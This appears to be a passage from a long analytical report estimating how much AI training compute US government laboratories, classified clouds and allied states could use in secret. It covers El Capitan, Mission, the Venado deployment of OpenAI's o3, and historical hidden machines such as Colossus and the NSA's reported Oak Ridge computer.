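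Complete language-model training runs on these machines have been small. Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), using 4,096 of Frontier's GPUs in 21 segments of up to 12 hours. The run used on the order of a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. The best-documented AI project on El Capitan, the protein work with ElMerFold, was mainly inference.

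The public record therefore supports the claim that laboratory staff and their university partners can train a very large model at a respectable speed on these machines, but it contains no example of them finishing one. Meta finished training a Llama model with more compute than GPT-4 used, on a cluster with roughly a third of El Capitan's capacity. This is partial evidence that the laboratory machines could do the same, but Meta used its own specialists and Nvidia chips.

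### What the arithmetic leaves out

A 100-day run on the whole of El Capitan would take 27 per cent of a year's capacity from weapons designers at three laboratories. A team willing to train more slowly could use only 4,150 nodes, the public limit for an ordinary job. At 35 per cent utilisation, that would provide 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, more than was needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. Each job is limited to 24 hours, but the team could save its progress and continue in the next job, as Geiping and colleagues did with 12-hour segments. Waiting in the queue between jobs would make the run take longer.

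Hardware failures also lengthen a training run. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, doubts that real applications will often fill an entire machine. In *SC'25 recap* (2025), he notes that the European supercomputer JUPITER used all 5,884 of its nodes for a benchmark of two hours and seven minutes, but that a large system in daily use rarely has every node working. El Capitan's first ranked run took an hour and three quarters. A 100-day training run is over a thousand times as long as either.

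Meta's Llama run had 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day stretch, about one every three hours, and most came from faulty hardware. At the same rate per chip, El Capitan would have one roughly every 70 minutes. Meta still kept its cluster doing useful training more than 90 per cent of the time, largely by automating recovery.

Livermore is better prepared for failures than most organisations. Its long simulations already save checkpoints and restart from them, and El Capitan has fast storage units called Rabbits among its nodes. Auten and Epperly describe a plan to run the checkpoint software on the Rabbits so that it would not compete with the main calculation. Failures would probably slow a training run somewhat but would not prevent it.

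The compute for experiments is a larger omission. Before a company starts a big run, it trains many smaller models to choose the architecture, data mixture and settings, and some of the large runs fail or disappoint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. An earlier analysis by the same group concluded that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments and only a minor share to the final training of released models. A laboratory with only enough time on El Capitan for one run would have to get everything right on the first attempt or copy a training recipe that someone else had already tested.

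Reinforcement learning adds to the computation required, and the formula estimates that addition poorly. The model has to generate long attempts at each task, and a chip's speed at this depends more on how fast it can read its memory than on its peak arithmetic. The MI300A is well suited to this work, with 128 gigabytes of memory and 5.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth, both well above the H100's. But the model also needs tasks to practise on, such as software projects with working tests. A classified network has no access to the internet, so the staff would have to build or import every practice environment.

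A secret project would have more trouble getting good data than getting enough of it. The government could collect web text as companies do, but companies also pay many specialists to write and grade examples. A secret project would have to buy such material through an intermediary or find people with security clearances to produce it. It would have decades of weapons data that no company has, but this would help with weapons physics and do little for general ability.

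A shortage of experienced staff may be the tightest constraint. AMD's software supports the usual AI tools, including PyTorch and JAX, but using tens of thousands of AMD chips efficiently still takes specialists, and most frontier developers have gained their experience on Nvidia or Google chips. The laboratories could hire or borrow people who have run large training projects, but this would take time and require security clearances, and outsiders might notice that well-known researchers had left their usual jobs.

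El Capitan could still be used for training despite these gaps, but they make 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP the most that one well-run project could achieve, even with priority over the weapons programme. A team doing this for the first time would more plausibly achieve a third or a half of that.

### Chips for weapons and chips for AI

The laboratories can no longer assume that each new generation of chips will be better for weapons work than the last. Manufacturers now design mainly for AI customers, who have little use for 64-bit arithmetic and would rather use its space on the chip for something else.

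Published specifications show a shift from 64-bit arithmetic toward the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI. El Capitan's chip, the MI300A, does 16-bit arithmetic eight or sixteen times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic, depending on which of its 64-bit units the programmer uses. NVIDIA (2026) advertises a system of up to 144 of its new Rubin GPUs with 5 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits and over 7 exaFLOP/s of AI performance "for science", about 1,400 times as much. The second figure presumably refers to a very low precision, so this ratio is not strictly comparable with El Capitan's. The 64-bit figure comes to about 35 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, against at least 61 trillion for the older MI300A. Replacing El Capitan's chips one for one with Rubin GPUs would therefore give a laboratory much more AI capacity but less native 64-bit speed.

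Programmers can imitate 64-bit arithmetic by combining many lower-precision operations, which works well for some calculations and poorly for others. Many weapons codes also depend less on arithmetic than on fetching scattered data from memory, another need that AI customers do not share. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) describes these needs as "not well represented in the broader cloud- and AI-driven market". Los Alamos has spent more than a decade persuading suppliers to make modest changes to their standard products.

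Los Alamos has divided its next classified computer, Mission, into three parts. Ranger uses ordinary processors, without GPUs, for the most complicated weapons simulations. Sandstone uses Rubin GPUs for smaller simulations and for training AI models, "including models with 500+ billion parameters". Starlight links the same GPUs more tightly to run large models that have already been trained.

To train a model on El Capitan, the government would have had to divert a machine that NNSA had bought for 64-bit work. For Mission, NNSA is openly buying hardware designed for AI training and putting it on a classified network, with stockpile work as the declared purpose. Large orders of AI chips for weapons laboratories are becoming normal, so an outside analyst can infer less from one about whether the government is secretly training a model.

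The market pushes the laboratories the same way. They are small customers compared with the cloud companies, which can outbid them and order years ahead. A laboratory that accepts standard AI chips can buy from the commercial supply, but one that insists on strong 64-bit hardware needs a manufacturer willing to make a special product. Either way, a very large order would compete with orders from the companies whose models the government wanted to match.

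### The planned machines

The Department of Energy has announced several new machines as part of the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump launched in November 2025 to combine the national laboratories' computers, data and AI for science. Most will go to Argonne and Oak Ridge, which are open science laboratories with no part in designing warheads.

| System and laboratory | Chips | Date | Status in late 2026 | Classified work? |
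|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | 2026 | Installation under way in May | No, open science |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, first Blackwell, later Rubin | No firm date | Planned; financing unclear | No, open science |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs | 2026 | Open to users since November | No; half of its time is for paying users |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X GPUs | 2028 | On order | No, open science |
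| Mission, Los Alamos | Nvidia Rubin GPUs and 2,300 separate Vera processors | 2027 | First part due in November | Yes, exclusively |
| Vision, Los Alamos | Nvidia Rubin GPUs | 2028 | On order | No |

Solstice is by far the largest of these machines and the least certain. The Department of Energy promised 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. In May 2026, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said the machine would use newer Rubin GPUs, according to gentic.news, a minor outlet. Lockwood notes that it is unclear who is paying for Solstice and where it will be located.

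In July, Argonne was still asking industry for help with a centre of 100,000 GPUs, with Nvidia as the main partner. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reported that the first phase alone would need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months, ten times the El Capitan contract. The article does not mention Solstice, but the laboratory, supplier and number of chips match Solstice's.

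The calculation for Solstice needs some care with advertised speeds. Buck gave 5,000 exaFLOP/s for 100,000 Rubin GPUs, or 50 petaFLOP/s each. The newsletter from Los Alamos gives 35 petaFLOP/s for Rubin at 8 bits and 10 for Blackwell, both with sparsity. Without sparsity, these figures halve to 17.5 and 5, so Buck's number probably refers to 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits and 35 per cent utilisation, 100 days would give:

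Blackwell: 10^5 × 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP

Rubin: 10^5 × 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 5.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The Blackwell version would roughly match the forum guess for a frontier model of 2026, and the Rubin version would reach four times that. The frontier will have moved by the time the machine runs, and at fivefold growth a year it would pass even the Rubin version less than a year after 2026. This is also the least secret of the designs, because private investors will want to know how the centre earns money, and DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* describes its purpose as training frontier models for open science. A government could later take over such a machine, but everyone who had booked time on it would notice.

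With 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, Equinox could reach 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 8 bits in 100 days, well over half of El Capitan's total with fewer than a quarter of the chips. Buck stressed that it has the same GPUs and software that companies use to build commercial AI. People from those companies would already know how to run it, so Equinox avoids one of El Capitan's handicaps. Lux could reach about 6 × 10^25 FLOP if one project had the entire machine. That is unlikely, because half of its time is reserved for the Genesis Mission, and the rest is available to AMD and other paying users.

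Mission is the most relevant machine for secret training. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it will run "exclusively in the classified space". The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 for the full deployment of Mission and Vision. In the newsletter's timetable, Starlight arrives in November 2026, Ranger and Sandstone arrive in September 2027, and classified production starts in March 2028.

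Starlight is a small machine with two racks of 72 Rubin GPUs each, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). If used for training, its 144 GPUs would perform about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a little over a third of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4.

Sandstone is the part meant for training, but the newsletter does not say how many GPUs it will have. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory* reported that Nvidia did not disclose the expected performance of Mission or Vision when it announced them. NNSA gave a target speed for El Capitan on the day it announced that contract. The reason for the difference may be commercial, or the design may not have been final, but outsiders know less about Mission at this stage than they knew about El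 Capitan.

The stated aim of training models with over 500 billion parameters could refer to either pretraining or fine-tuning, so it does not settle whether the machines could train a frontier model. Pretraining a model of that size on ten trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at six FLOP per parameter per token, if every parameter took part in processing each token. Fine-tuning an existing one on weapons data might take a thousandth of that.

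Los Alamos would need about 5,000 Rubin GPUs in Sandstone to equal the whole of El Capitan at 8 bits. It would need about 25,000 to reach 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, and several times more to match whatever the companies are training by 2028.

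## AI models already running on classified systems

Los Alamos has been running a commercial OpenAI model on a classified network since 2025, using Venado, a supercomputer built in 2024 with Nvidia chips. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

### How OpenAI's model reached Venado

Los Alamos was open about its plans to use Venado for classified work. When the machine was new, staff showed it to journalists and discussed AI for both public and classified research, including language models for internal use, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024).

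The agreement with OpenAI followed on 30 January 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install models from the company's o-series, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Venado would then move to a classified network and serve researchers from all three weapons laboratories. OpenAI had not yet chosen a model, and its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* specified "o1 or another o-series model", which Microsoft would help deploy. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported that the company announced the deal at a Washington meeting with members of Congress and Trump administration representatives.

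Most business customers use OpenAI's models over the internet, with their software sending questions to the company's servers and getting answers back. Nobody can do that with classified data, so OpenAI had to hand over the model's weights. Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for the company's developer platform, said in BG2's *Inside OpenAI Enterprise*, a podcast interview from September 2025, "we literally had to bring the weights of the model physically into their supercomputer." OpenAI's engineers then had to make the model work with Venado's chips and internal network, in a building where they could not carry phones or other electronics.

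Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. A briefcase can hold a model's weights, which take up little space compared with training data. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, the model it delivered, but even a trillion parameters at two bytes each would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single drive.

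The accounts differ on when Venado moved to the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote on 28 August that the machine had moved "earlier this year", while Vox puts the move in August and says that researchers had used the model for many kinds of science before then. If Vox is right, the briefcases arrived before the move, and the guards were there mainly to protect OpenAI's trade secrets. Wu, however, writes that Venado was already cut off from outside networks when the briefcases were delivered.

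The August announcement named o3. NNSA (2025) contains almost the same text but uses only the term "o-series". OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier, so the model on Venado was already a generation behind. A company can update its own servers overnight, but each new model for a classified machine has to be delivered and installed separately.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has since delivered a newer model. In December 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, referred to "one of our frontier models" on Venado without naming it, according to OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025). Vox still named o3 four months later. Los Alamos could have replaced the model without any visible change to the building, its power supply or its chips.

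### What the laboratories do with it

Los Alamos listed the official uses as plutonium ageing, safeguards against biological threats and "other pressing national security research areas". Wu said that in their daily work, scientists analyse large amounts of data with o3 and discuss the design of their experiments with it. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the model.

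Brian Spears, Livermore's director of AI, described a more ambitious use at the same OpenAI event as Weil. His laboratory was developing chains of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). One agent plans which simulations to run, another sets them up, and others run them and write the code to analyse the results. A scientist would review the results and decide what to try next. Spears did not say which computers or networks these agents used. On a classified machine, such a system would mix AI work with ordinary simulation, and even a colleague with access to the job queue might struggle to tell how much computing time each used.

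The public knows the machine, the supplier and at least one model, but not how many people use the model, what they ask it, how much of Venado is set aside for it, or whether the laboratories have altered it. OpenAI knows little more. Wu said the company does "not have much visibility" into the work, because the usage records stay on the laboratory's own systems and OpenAI receives only feedback. When a model runs on an AI company's own servers, the company can look for customers who break its rules, but at Los Alamos OpenAI has to trust the laboratory to follow them.

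A private company's model can therefore run where neither the public nor the company can see what it does. Los Alamos is open about the computer itself, but the model's use is undisclosed. The lab let the Vox reporter see the cabinets but did not let him question the model.

The move was also hard to miss for scientists who had been using Venado, because it cut off several of their research projects.

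A reader of *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a LessWrong post about the Vox article, asked why officials had chosen to tell the public about Venado at all. The publicity helped OpenAI, which wanted government business, and the laboratory, which wanted recruits and budgets. A deployment without those benefits might never become public, so the announced cases could be unrepresentative of all deployments.

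### Running, adapting and training

Venado could not have trained a frontier model. It has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each containing a GPU about as fast as an H100. By the same calculation as for El Capitan, with 35 per cent utilisation at 16 bits, 100 days on the whole machine would give:

2,560 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than half the estimate for GPT-4. At that rate, training a model with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the forum guess for a leading 2026 model, would take about 46 years. Vox gives Venado's speed as around 10 exaFLOP/s, but that matches the chip's advertised 8-bit speed with sparsity, about four times the 16-bit figure used here.

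Venado can easily run a trained model. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up a terabyte. Each Grace Hopper chip has at least 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so about a dozen chips could hold a copy, and Venado has room for well over a hundred copies.

Fine-tuning can also take little enough compute to run on an existing machine. A project that used a thousandth of that 2026 model's compute would need about 17 days on Venado. A laboratory could train a company's model further on secret data and end up with capabilities the company had never measured. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Los Alamos has done this with o3, but doing so would not require a new building or a large order of chips.

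Vox comes closest to reporting such a case, saying that the records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests are "now training data for artificial intelligence". Read literally, this means the laboratories are training models on classified data. But the phrase could refer to small, specialised models that predict the results of simulations, or to o3 reading test data while it answers a question. Grider also showed the reporter a library of magnetic tapes where Los Alamos keeps its most sensitive nuclear data off any accessible network. The article is weak evidence that anyone has changed o3's weights.

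Other agencies had language models on classified networks before Los Alamos did. Microsoft told Bloomberg in May 2024 that it had put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, where the model could read users' files but not learn from them. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025 and said agencies were already using them in classified settings. The company had adapted the models to refuse fewer requests involving classified material, which implies some extra training, though not necessarily on classified data or on a government computer.

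MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that Pentagon officials were discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. This would be fine-tuning, since the companies would start from models they already had.

| Case | Status | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 for intelligence agencies | Announced 2024 | Inference |
| o3 on Venado | Running since 2025 | Inference; any fine-tuning undisclosed |
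| Claude Gov | In use since 2025 or earlier | Fine-tuning by the company, then inference |
| Nuclear test records as "training data" at Los Alamos | Reported 2026 | Unclear; possibly training of small specialised models |
| Military models trained on classified data | Under discussion in March 2026 | Fine-tuning |
| Models of over 500 billion parameters on Mission | Classified production due in March 2028 | Fine-tuning or pretraining |

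None of the current deployments is known to involve pretraining a general model on a classified network. Of the systems covered here, Mission is the only one where pretraining is a serious possibility.

### Renting classified compute

A government can rent AI capacity beyond what its laboratories have. On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, set up with Amazon, for Secret-level Restricted Data. It was the first cloud NNSA had authorised for such data across the whole agency. The service connects the laboratories with the plants that make weapon parts and will run NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission.

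NNSA did not say how many chips the service has. It listed product development, digital engineering, simulation and data analysis as uses, which sounds more like shared engineering software than a training cluster. But if the agency later added many AI chips, it might have little reason to announce them. El Capitan became public through its contract, its delivery and its place in the TOP500. A customer who rents more capacity in an existing cloud can avoid all three, and the supplier has no record-breaking machine to advertise.

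On the same day, Dave Levy, who runs Amazon's public-sector cloud business, said the company's wider plan was to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for government customers, with a goal of 1.3 gigawatts, according to MeriTalk. The money would go to data centres for Amazon's government cloud, which mainly serves unclassified work, and for its separate Secret and Top Secret regions. The split among the three is not public.

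CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the largest AI developers, has a similar plan. In July 2026 it announced that it would run its platform inside accredited secure facilities for intelligence and defence agencies, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). Its partner, the defence contractor Leidos, is to handle accreditation, security design and cyber operations. Constantin describes the bottleneck as clearance rather than chips. This too is an announced collaboration, so an outsider cannot add it to any count of classified compute.

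### What 1.3 gigawatts could train

Epoch AI's figures for commercial sites allow a rough conversion from power to compute. Colossus 2 and the Stargate site in Abilene together have about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 was the largest operating site in September 2026, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, so the two together should draw no more than about 1.9 gigawatts. That gives at least 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

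1,300 MW × 1,100 H100-equivalents per MW ≈ 1.4 million H100-equivalents

The true number could be quite different. A data centre full of actual H100s needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, which would lower the total to about 900,000. Nvidia's Rubin chips do more work per watt and might raise it towards 3 million. Amazon also designs its own AI chips, and it is unclear whether the 1.3 gigawatts covers whole buildings or only the computers inside them.

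The next table uses the middle estimate and assumes 35 per cent utilisation at 16-bit precision. The classified shares are illustrative, since nobody outside the company and its customers knows the real share.

| Classified share | Power | H100-equivalents | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 130 MW | 140,000 | 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 30 per cent | 390 MW | 430,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
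| All of it | 1,300 MW | 1.4 million | 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

A tenth of Amazon's planned capacity would be about three times El Capitan's capacity for AI work and close to what Grok 4 needed. With 30 per cent, the government could match the rough estimate of what a leading 2026 model would need. If Amazon builds the capacity it has promised, the classified clouds will be a more plausible place for a frontier-scale run than any laboratory machine now installed.

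A training run would need the capacity to be in one place, or in a few places with very fast links between them, but Amazon is spreading it over at least three separate systems. Amazon's customers will also want most of it for inference, because thousands of analysts asking questions use a lot of chips. Taking 390 megawatts from them for 100 days would cause complaints, unless Amazon had built that block for training from the start. By the time the whole 1.3 gigawatts is running, the leading companies will probably be training with several times more compute than in 2026.

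The cloud avoids some of the problems El Capitan would have. It uses standard commercial chips, and Anthropic already trains models on Amazon's own chips, so the software for doing this exists. Amazon can order the hardware along with everything it buys for private customers, which makes a government purchase harder to spot. The buildings would still be visible from above, but a data centre for secret work can look much like any other.

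An agency might see little point in doing an entire training run in secret. A company could pretrain a model in its ordinary data centres, where everyone expects it to train models, and deliver a copy to the classified cloud for further training. The government would then have a secret model after doing only a small fraction of the computing in secret. The company would know what it had delivered but might not know how the government changed or used it.

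### "No longer set the pace"

Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, explained the move to the cloud at an Amazon conference on the day of the announcement. He said his agency had been the leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years, but industry now spends far more on AI than the government does. "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace," he said, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. He compared AI to a river in which industry is in the middle, where the current is fastest, and an agency that builds its own separate system drifts toward the bank.

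Williams also said that the government could no longer take five to seven years to buy a computer. El Capitan took about six and a half years from the call for proposals to the finished machine. If the training compute of frontier models kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase about 3,000 times in five years. That growth may not continue, but if it does, frontier models will need far more compute by the time a machine bought on the old schedule is delivered than they did when it was ordered.

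He was speaking about a supplier's product at that supplier's event, so some enthusiasm was to be expected. People at the laboratories with less reason to promote a product have said much the same. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that, for the first time on a really big scale, "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". In Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026), the manager of Sandia's high-performance computing team described the search for suitable chips as "a bit stressful". His team has been testing processors from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up, because the large manufacturers are short of supply and design mainly for AI. NextSilicon's processors might help Sandia with weapons simulation, but they are not an alternative to Nvidia's for training a frontier model.

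Dependence on industry makes some kinds of secrecy harder. A secret frontier project would need a company's chips, probably its data centres, and almost certainly its researchers and training methods. Each supplier adds people who know about part of the project, and a company can refuse to take part. Vox mentions a feud between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026, which shows that an AI developer can clash publicly with its largest potential customer.

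But depending on private companies also makes a secret government project easier to hide. In the 1990s, a weapons laboratory that bought the world's largest computer stood out because hardly anyone else wanted one. Companies now build much larger machines every year, and a government project inside one of these companies would be a small part of a very large business.

### France and Britain

France has gone further than any other European state in announcing a classified computer specifically for AI. Its defence ministry set up an AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024 and ordered a machine, later named Asgard, for the Mont-Valérien fortress outside Paris. Sébastien Lecornu, then the defence minister, promised the most powerful classified AI supercomputer in Europe. He said it would have no internet connection and would be maintained by French citizens with security clearances. The stated purpose was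 to let the armed forces and defence companies use secret data for AI without sending it to a foreign cloud.

The ministry announced the machine, its location and its general purpose, as the Americans do. "Most powerful in Europe" is a poor guide to its size, because hardly any other European government has announced a classified AI computer to compare it with. Although the project was meant to make France more independent, its hardware supplier was HPE, the American company that built El Capitan and Venado. The ministry chose HPE and the French telecoms company Orange over a bid from France's own supercomputer maker, Atos.

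France has a domestic source of models in Mistral AI, a Paris company that trains its own large language models. The ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026. France could therefore repeat the Venado arrangement without an American AI developer, and Mistral's staff could help adapt the models to military data. Pretraining a frontier model would be harder, because even Mistral has far less compute than the largest American companies.

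Britain's best-known supercomputers are either classified or built for AI, but not both. In 2020 the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains British warheads, announced Vulcan, with a planned speed of about 7 petaFLOP/s, less than half a per cent of El Capitan's. Vulcan also uses ordinary processors instead of GPUs, so it would be nearly useless for training a large model.

The AI machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 of the same Grace Hopper chips as Venado and serves open research. The government could in principle move it to a classified network, as Los Alamos did with Venado, but hundreds of university researchers would lose their access. A 100-day run on the whole machine would give about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little below the estimate for GPT-4.

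The British government also buys cloud services from American companies for classified work. In September 2025, the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google for a cloud that runs on British soil and is cut off from the internet. Like NNSA's cloud with Amazon, it could run a company's finished model for users with security clearances, but the contract is worth about a hundredth of the $50 billion that Amazon may spend on its cloud regions for the US government.

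## Past cases of hidden government computing

Britain once hid its computers far more thoroughly than it does now. Early in 1944, codebreakers at Bletchley Park, north of London, began using Colossus, an electronic machine designed by Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers, to help break the cipher on the German high command's teleprinter messages. Ten were working by the end of the war. The government then had most of them broken up. GCHQ, its peacetime codebreaking agency, kept two until about 1960, and Flowers burned his drawings on orders.

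The British public knew nothing about Colossus, a wartime codebreaking computer, for three decades. ENIAC, an American machine that the US Army showed to the press in February 1946, got the credit for being the first electronic computer. Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle, spent several years asking about Britain's wartime machines, and in 1975 the government released some photographs. Randell described Colossus in detail the next year at a conference at Los Alamos. GCHQ did not release its 1945 technical history of the codebreaking until 2000.

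The roughly 300 people in the section that ran the machines kept quiet about them for decades after the war. The hardware was also easy to hide, because each Colossus fitted in a room and the Post Office could build it from the kinds of valves and telephone parts it already used. The Soviet Union knew long before the British public did that Britain was reading at least some of this German traffic, because John Cairncross, a Soviet spy at Bletchley, passed on decoded messages in 1943, before the first Colossus was running.

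### The National Security Agency at Oak Ridge

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American counterpart of GCHQ and is unrelated to the NNSA. It has publicly described some of its old machines, but only long after they were important. A display at its museum describes RISSMAN, a system for processing intercepted signals that often ran around the clock until the end of the Cold War. According to the museum, the agency opened its own chip plant in 1991, partly because commercial makers could not meet its needs and partly because some of the chips were highly classified.

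The closest known case to a secret supercomputer alongside an open one is a machine the NSA reportedly built at Oak Ridge. James Bamford, a journalist who had covered the agency for three decades, described it in Wired in March 2012. He wrote that a government programme launched in 2004 to make supercomputers a thousand times faster had an open track and a secret track at Oak Ridge. The open track produced Jaguar, a Cray machine that ranked as the world's fastest in 2009. On the secret track, according to Bamford, the NSA built a faster machine and adapted it for breaking codes. He placed this work in Building 5300, the Multiprogram Research Facility, which had a staff of 318.

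Bamford relied on unnamed former intelligence officials for the central claim. One told him that the agency had made an enormous breakthrough, and that only a few leaders and senior staff of the congressional intelligence committees had heard about it. Bamford also had on-the-record sources, such as William Binney, a former senior NSA technical official, but in his interview for Democracy Now!'s *Exposed*, Bamford cited them on eavesdropping, not on the Oak Ridge computer. He also told the programme that the NSA was still working on a machine there that would be the world's fastest. He may have meant the next model, since he had written in his article that the first was already running.

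The building was already public when Bamford revealed its reported purpose, although he wrote in an account for IRE, an association of investigative journalists, that he had revealed the complex for the first time. Conference slides from 2005 by Oak Ridge National Laboratory list "computing space" among the building's contents. The next year Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2006) announced in its magazine that construction had begun in February 2005 and that the building would cover 214,000 square feet and be fully in use by spring 2007. The article describes classified space for nuclear nonproliferation, cyber security, the analysis of maps and images, and "myriad special activities". It mentions neither the NSA nor a supercomputer. The closest it comes is a reference to "Work for Others", the programme under which the Energy Department's laboratories do projects for other agencies.

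Bamford's article did not change this public description. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Facilities* page, as archived in October 2012, seven months after the article, has almost the same text, now in the present tense. The page lists the laboratory's open supercomputing centre separately and does not link the two entries. General Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, denied parts of Bamford's article before Congress, but the questions were about intercepting Americans' calls and emails. Neither the agency nor the laboratory appears to have confirmed since then that the computer exists.

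The reported breakthrough is harder to judge than the machine. Bamford suggested that one target was the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher in use almost everywhere, and he described the NSA's method to Democracy Now! as "brute force". With its shortest key, that cipher has 2^128 possible keys. Suppose a computer could test 10^18 keys per second, which is generous even for an exascale machine. To try them all, it would need:

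3.4 × 10^38 keys ÷ 10^18 keys per second ≈ 3.4 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 10 trillion years

Faster hardware alone could not have broken the cipher. If there was a breakthrough, the agency must have either found a mathematical weakness in the cipher or attacked older ciphers and weak passwords. Fourteen years after the article, outsiders still cannot tell which it was, or whether the official was exaggerating.

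Bamford also reported a plan for two more buildings, with about 200 megawatts of power, to reach one exaFLOP/s by 2018. Frontier, the open computer at Oak Ridge, became the first machine in the TOP500 to pass that speed in 2022. It is unknown whether the NSA had already done so.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has since published plans for another classified computing building. Its specification sheet for builders, *Government Computing Facility*, describes a building of about 329,000 square feet, with two data halls and 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. The design has to meet the intelligence agencies' security standards, so the customer is presumably one of them, but the laboratory names neither the customer nor the computer. In a separate notice, the laboratory estimates the contract at $200 million and expects to award it in March 2027. The $200 million can only be for the building,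 since enough AI chips to use 100 megawatts would cost billions.

At the earlier rate of 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the building could hold 77,000 to 110,000 of them, about twice El Capitan's capacity for AI work. Filled with AI chips, it could provide at most about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, less than the estimate for Grok 4. Its stated purpose is data analysis, and the laboratory mentions high-performance computing but not AI. The building's number and floor area are public years before it opens, but the agency that will use it is not.

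### The Utah Data Center

The NSA did not try to hide its data centre at Bluffdale, south of Salt Lake City, and could not have done so. The Army Corps of Engineers managed the construction and awarded the main contract openly in 2010. Officials released basic facts at the groundbreaking in January 2011. Bamford told Democracy Now! that the complex would cover a million square feet and cost $2 billion, and that the town had to extend its boundaries to include it. The Salt Lake Tribune (2013) put the cost at $1.5 billion, and Bamford's higher figure may include equipment.

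Outsiders knew the size of the building but could say much less about what was inside. Wired added estimates from people in the computer industry to the official facts, but the NSA would not vouch for the results, according to the Deseret News article *National Security Agency not vouching for details about its Utah spy center*. The best-known estimate was that the centre could store up to a yottabyte (10^24 bytes), or about 500 quintillion pages of text. This was far too high, since a yottabyte would have filled 250 billion of the four-terabyte disks then on sale, several hundred times as many disks as the whole industry made in a year.

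Electricity and water use are better guides to the centre's computing power, because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which a cooling system has to remove. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, puts the centre's consumption at 65 megawatts but gives no source, so the figure is only a rough guide. When a local reporter asked Bluffdale for the centre's water records, the city withheld them, and the NSA argued that someone could use them to work out the computing power inside. Utah's records committee ordered their release in 2014.

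Even a perfect estimate of the centre's computing power would not have shown how the agency used it. The centre's official name referred to a national cybersecurity initiative, while Bamford described it as a store for intercepted communications that would also help with codebreaking. The government has never published how many computers the centre holds, what data is on them, or which programmes use them.

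### WindsorGreen

Details of another codebreaking computer became public through carelessness. In December 2016 a security researcher using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found a backup drive at New York University that had no password. It held hundreds of pages about WindsorGreen, a computer that the university, IBM and the Defense Department had been developing, according to The Intercept's *NYU Accidentally Exposed Military Code-Breaking Computer Project to Entire Internet* (2017). The researcher told the university, which took the files down, but nobody knows who else had copied them by then.

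The documents date from 2005 to 2012, and their progress estimates imply that the computer could not have been ready before 2014. They belonged to IBM and were apparently not classified, though some carried warnings restricting them to US government agencies. Only American citizens could work on the project, and some positions required a top-secret clearance.

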